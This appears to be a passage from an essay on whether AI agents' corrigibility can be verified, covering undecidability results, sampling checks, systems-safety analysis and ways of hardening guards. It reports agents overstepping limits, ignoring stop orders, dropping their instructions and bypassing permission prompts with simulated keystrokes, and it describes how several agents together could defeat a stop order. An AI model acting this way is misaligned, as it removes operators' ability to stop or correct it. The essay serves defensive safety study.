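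### No program can judge every agent

Nayebi considers an agent that someone has hacked, so that it may now run any code at all. He proves that no program can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility:

1. Suppose such a program exists.
2. Take any other program *P*. Build an agent that runs *P* and idles until *P* finishes. If *P* finishes, the agent takes one forbidden action, such as breaking the stop channel.
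3. This agent violates corrigibility exactly if *P* eventually finishes.
4. The supposed program could therefore tell whether any program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that looks for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still an open problem when he wrote. A proof would settle this case, but there are infinitely many others.

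The theorem rules out a single method that works for all agents, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe, such as one that can only read log files. The theorem also assumes an environment in which the forbidden action works. If the server refuses every request to break the channel, the Goldbach program can't break it, whatever it finds. The reversed-goal certificates for the maintenance agent depend only on its permitted actions, so they hold for any program it might run.

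Nayebi correctly concludes that no filter, proof system or sandbox can decide the question for every agent and environment. But a sandbox only has to make an agent's attempt fail, which doesn't require predicting what the agent will try.

Pérez-Acle shows that what a detector can confirm also depends on the rule. If the rule is a ban, such as "never break the channel", running the program will eventually reveal any violation, though no method can confirm every safe program. If the rule is a duty, such as "eventually answer every request", no method can confirm every violation either, because a late answer looks the same as one that will never come. "The agent eventually obeys every stop command" is a duty, but adding a deadline, such as ten seconds, makes every violation detectable.

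He also proves that any rulebook of *n* bits that never approves an unsafe program will fail to approve some safe program of about *n* bits, so a longer rulebook doesn't close the gap. His simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that such cases are rare unless someone constructs them on purpose. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for Nayebi's hacked agent.

### Checking a limited number of steps

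The halting problem does not arise if the checker looks only at the first *H* steps, because every run then ends. Nayebi claims that safety over a limited horizon can be checked efficiently, where "safe" means that the probability of a violation within *H* steps is exactly zero. His test simulates the agent many times, adds random noise to each result to protect privacy, and averages the results. It reports "safe" if the average is below 1/4.

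But an agent that violates corrigibility in 10% of runs would also average about 0.1, so it would pass the test as safe. The proof also allows the average to be off by as much as 1/2, which is enough for a perfectly safe agent to score 0.4 and fail. More runs would fix this second problem, because once the error is below 1/4, the test reliably separates agents with no risk from agents whose risk is at least 1/2.

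A stricter test would drop the privacy noise and reject any agent that commits a single violation. It would have a 95% chance of catching an agent after five runs if the agent's risk of a violation is one half per run, after about 3,000 runs if the risk is one in a thousand, and after about 3 million if it is one in a million. With privacy noise at a typical setting, detecting a risk of one in a thousand would take roughly 20 million runs.

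Nayebi's claim, as stated, probably wouldn't hold even with a better test. Suppose an agent picks a random answer to a logic puzzle and breaks the channel only if the answer is correct. Its risk is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. An efficient test that always distinguished zero risk from a tiny risk could therefore efficiently determine whether any such puzzle has a solution. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible for NP-complete puzzles.

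The proof assumes that the checker can run the agent and its environment in a simulator any number of times and can recognise every violation. Some violations may not appear before the simulation ends. Nayebi, for example, requires any agent created by the original agent to remain corrigible in all future rounds, which a short simulation can't confirm. An agent may also wait until after the simulation to commit a violation. Pérez-Acle tested the Goldbach program at up to a million steps and found it acceptable every time.

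For programs without randomness, a time limit provably makes exact checking possible, but any checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole limit on some program. If the limit is a year of operation, the check could take about a year.

Sampling is still useful for finding common failures and measuring risks a company is willing to accept. It can't replace a proof that the agent has no way to reach an uncorrectable state.

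### Where do the facts and actions come from?

The discussion so far takes the model as given, but someone has to write it, because too few losses of control have been recorded to learn it from. They could start with systems safety, which studies accidents in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies three of the field's methods to an imagined AI company whose coding agents can change the company's own software.

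One of the methods, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts by listing the losses the company wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The analysts then draw a diagram of who controls what. For each command in the diagram, they ask whether harm could follow if someone failed to give it, gave it when it wasn't needed, or gave it at the wrong time. Finally, they look for causes. The analysts identified six losses, eight hazards and about 250 detailed scenarios, and condensed the scenarios into roughly 30 types.

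Two of the resulting requirements matter most for correction. First, overseers must be able to detect and stop a safety-relevant action before the agent can complete it. If they can't, the system has to slow the agent down or hold back its outputs. According to the public documents behind the analysis, a person reviews flagged activity after about 30 minutes. If a maintenance agent's operators needed that long to react, the agent would have to wait half an hour between risky actions.

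The second is the rule against dependencies that block a safe shutdown. If one arises, the system must restore the ability to shut down before the agent may continue safety-relevant actions. In the maintenance example, this would freeze the agent in state 3 until the operators had repaired the stop channel. A frozen agent is passive, so only states 6, 7 and 8 would remain uncorrectable, even if the agent would otherwise resist. But the freeze would have to work without the stop channel, which is broken in state 3.

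The scenarios are also a good source of missing facts. Four of them show what the eight-state model leaves out:

| Scenario | What the eight-state model assumes | Fact to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent keeps using a saved login after the operators withdraw its access | Withdrawing access works at once | the agent has a saved login |
| The stop command needs the agent's process to cooperate | The command works whenever the channel does | the process responds |
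| Programs that the agent started keep running after it stops | Only a second copy can survive a stop | a background program is running |
| The agent's process moves to another machine | The operators know where to send the command | the operators know the agent's location |

The analysis also examined the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. It found a named role with the power to expand a deployment early, but none with the power to restrict one. A modeller might list "pause the agent" as always available when nobody has clear authority to do it.

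The paper describes its results as an incomplete list of candidates. They depend on the analysts' judgement and on public documents, and a language model helped generate the scenarios. Other analysts would probably find different candidates.

### When an agent loses its instructions

A model of servers and keys might easily leave out the agent's memory. Language models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks the surrounding software often replaces earlier text with a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the summary keeps the task but drops the limits on what the agent may do.

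They ran five language models on simulated office and server tasks. Every task was legitimate, and the agent could always finish properly or ask for help. In the first experiment, they varied three things: whether the agent was under pressure, whether it could still see its limits, and whether a forbidden action was technically possible. Six kinds of task, five models, eight conditions and five repetitions gave 1,200 runs. The table shows how often the agent carried out a forbidden action, with 300 runs in each cell:

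| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits visible | 0% | 9% |
| Limits missing | 0% | 55% |

Pressure made much less difference, raising the overall rate from 14.5% to 17.7%. In one task, the agent was preparing a software release when it received an order to stop. It published the release anyway, or otherwise overstepped its limits, in 22.5% of 200 runs.

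Ying and colleagues then tried ten new kinds of task that put agents under pressure, with the limits missing and a forbidden action possible. Agents broke the limits in 62% of 250 runs, with rates from 30% to 92% depending on the model. When the researchers repeated the runs with the limits visible, the rate fell to zero. They also tested summaries on four kinds of task. Agents broke the limits in 87% of 100 runs when the summary left them out, and in none of 100 runs when it kept them.

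The 87% comes from the four kinds of task with the highest rates, so it isn't typical. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so the study can't show how often ordinary summaries lose them. The zeros in the first column are true by definition, because an agent can't carry out an action that doesn't exist.

Even so, the study shows how a model can go wrong. Suppose the operators have told the maintenance agent never to take the key, so the modeller leaves that action out. The certificate is valid only while the agent still has the instruction. If the software shortens the agent's context and drops the instruction, the agent may take the key, but the three facts stay the same and no detector registers a change. The modeller could add a fourth fact, "the agent can see its limits", but blocking the action on the server would be safer.

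### How errors in the model act

When a model leaves out an action, the direction of the resulting error depends on whom that action would help. Suppose the maintenance agent sometimes restores a server from an old backup, which overwrites both the stop channel's settings and the list of administrators. The modeller considers this routine and leaves it out. The real agent can then go from state 1 to state 6 in one move that the model doesn't contain and the guard doesn't block.

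Suppose the operators can cut the power to the server room, but the modeller forgot to include this. The detector reports state 6 as uncorrectable, although the operators could still stop the agent. The guard may then block useful work to avoid a state that isn't dangerous.

| Mistake | Usual result |
| --- | --- |
| Leaves out a way for the agent to weaken control | hidden danger |
| Includes a remedy that doesn't work, such as an expired backup key | hidden danger |
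| Leaves out a way for the operators to regain control | false alarms |
| Includes a harmful agent action that the server already blocks | false alarms |

A certificate can contain either kind of error. A proof that the agent can't reach state 6 is worthless if the model omits the backup restore, and a proof that the operators can't stop the agent once it is in state 6 is wrong if they can cut the power. Formally verifying the checker doesn't help, because the checker only tests the proof against the model and can't detect where the model differs from the servers.

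Modellers can also miss danger by looking at one agent at a time. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes five agents that run a computing centre. The government has ordered a program there to stop. From the normal starting state, no single agent can defeat the order. But a scheduling agent can label the program critical and create a standby copy that the order doesn't cover, and another agent, whose job is to keep services running, can then start the copy. Of the 31 possible groups of agents, 10 can defeat the order.

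If the program is already critical and a standby copy exists, the agent that restarts services can defeat a stop order by itself. A check that covers only the normal starting state would miss this. The paper finds that a stop order prevents every violation in the model only if it stays in force when part of the system fails, covers later copies, and lets only authorised people lift it. Such an order also blocks some legitimate restarts.

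### Agents that find what modellers missed

A guard fails if the agent finds a way around it that the modellers left out, and this has already happened on a small scale. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* cites incidents from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the agent got past permission prompts by running a script that simulated keystrokes. Most modellers would have listed "approve a command" as an action that only the operators could take.

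*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examines 22 reported incidents in which agents attempted or carried out something outside their approved limits. In 20 of them, the environment allowed the action to succeed. This figure probably overstates how often barriers fail, because people are less likely to report blocked attempts. But it is a good reason not to assume that an action is impossible just because a rule forbids it.

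Persistence makes small gaps more dangerous. Bouke treats each attempt as having a probability *e* of escaping the limits and a probability *g* of the agent stopping safely. If these stay constant and nothing else ends the run, the chance of an escape within *K* attempts is

*e*/(*e* + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *e* − *g*)*ᴷ*].

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of finding an action that the model omits. An agent that never gives up has a 63% chance of finding one within 100 attempts, compared with about 9% for an agent that has a 10% chance of stopping after each attempt. In 13 of Bouke's 22 incidents, the agent carried on when it should have stopped.

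More capable agents are likely to find more of these gaps, and nobody can prove that a list of real-world actions is complete. Companies can use AI models other than the guarded agent to look for actions missing from the list.

### Making the model safer to rely on

A modeller can choose which errors to risk. A conservative model includes every harmful action the agent might be able to take, except those that the server has been shown to block in tests. It includes only remedies that have worked in a stop drill. Most mistakes in such a model will cause false alarms rather than hide danger.

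If a company takes this too far, the guard will block everything. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. For the remaining programs, either answer is acceptable. To avoid blocking everything, the company could list the jobs that the maintenance agent has to do, such as making backups and checking logs, prove that those are safe, and refuse or review anything else.

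Restricting the environment shortens the list of actions. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* attributes the undecidability to combining a language model with a general-purpose computer. An agent that can run any program has too many possible actions to list, but the modeller only needs to know which facts about human control those programs can change. If the agent runs its code in a sealed container with no connection to the stop channel or the keys, its programs can't affect either, whatever they compute.

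The company then has to trust the container, which is easier to test than the agent. It should test the actual configuration, because a model leaves out mistakes in how the container was set up. *Pandora's Toolbox* also proves that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so the tests should include every agent that shares the same servers.

Even a good model goes out of date. The systems-safety analysis describes how companies grant exceptions to access rules and forget to remove them, and how an agent can be updated while its monitoring still suits the old version. A company should therefore recheck the model whenever it changes the agent, its tools or its permissions. It could also track the number and age of the exceptions.

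The most direct check is to compare the model's prediction with the real system after each move. If the stop channel fails after the agent creates a log file, either something else broke the channel or the model is missing an effect. The operators can pause the agent, correct the model and test the certificate again, but only if they can still pause the agent after the first unexpected effect. In the backup example, a single move removes both the channel and the key, so the comparison would reveal the mistake too late. A second stop channel, with its own machine, login and staff, would make it less likely that one unexpected action could disable both channels.
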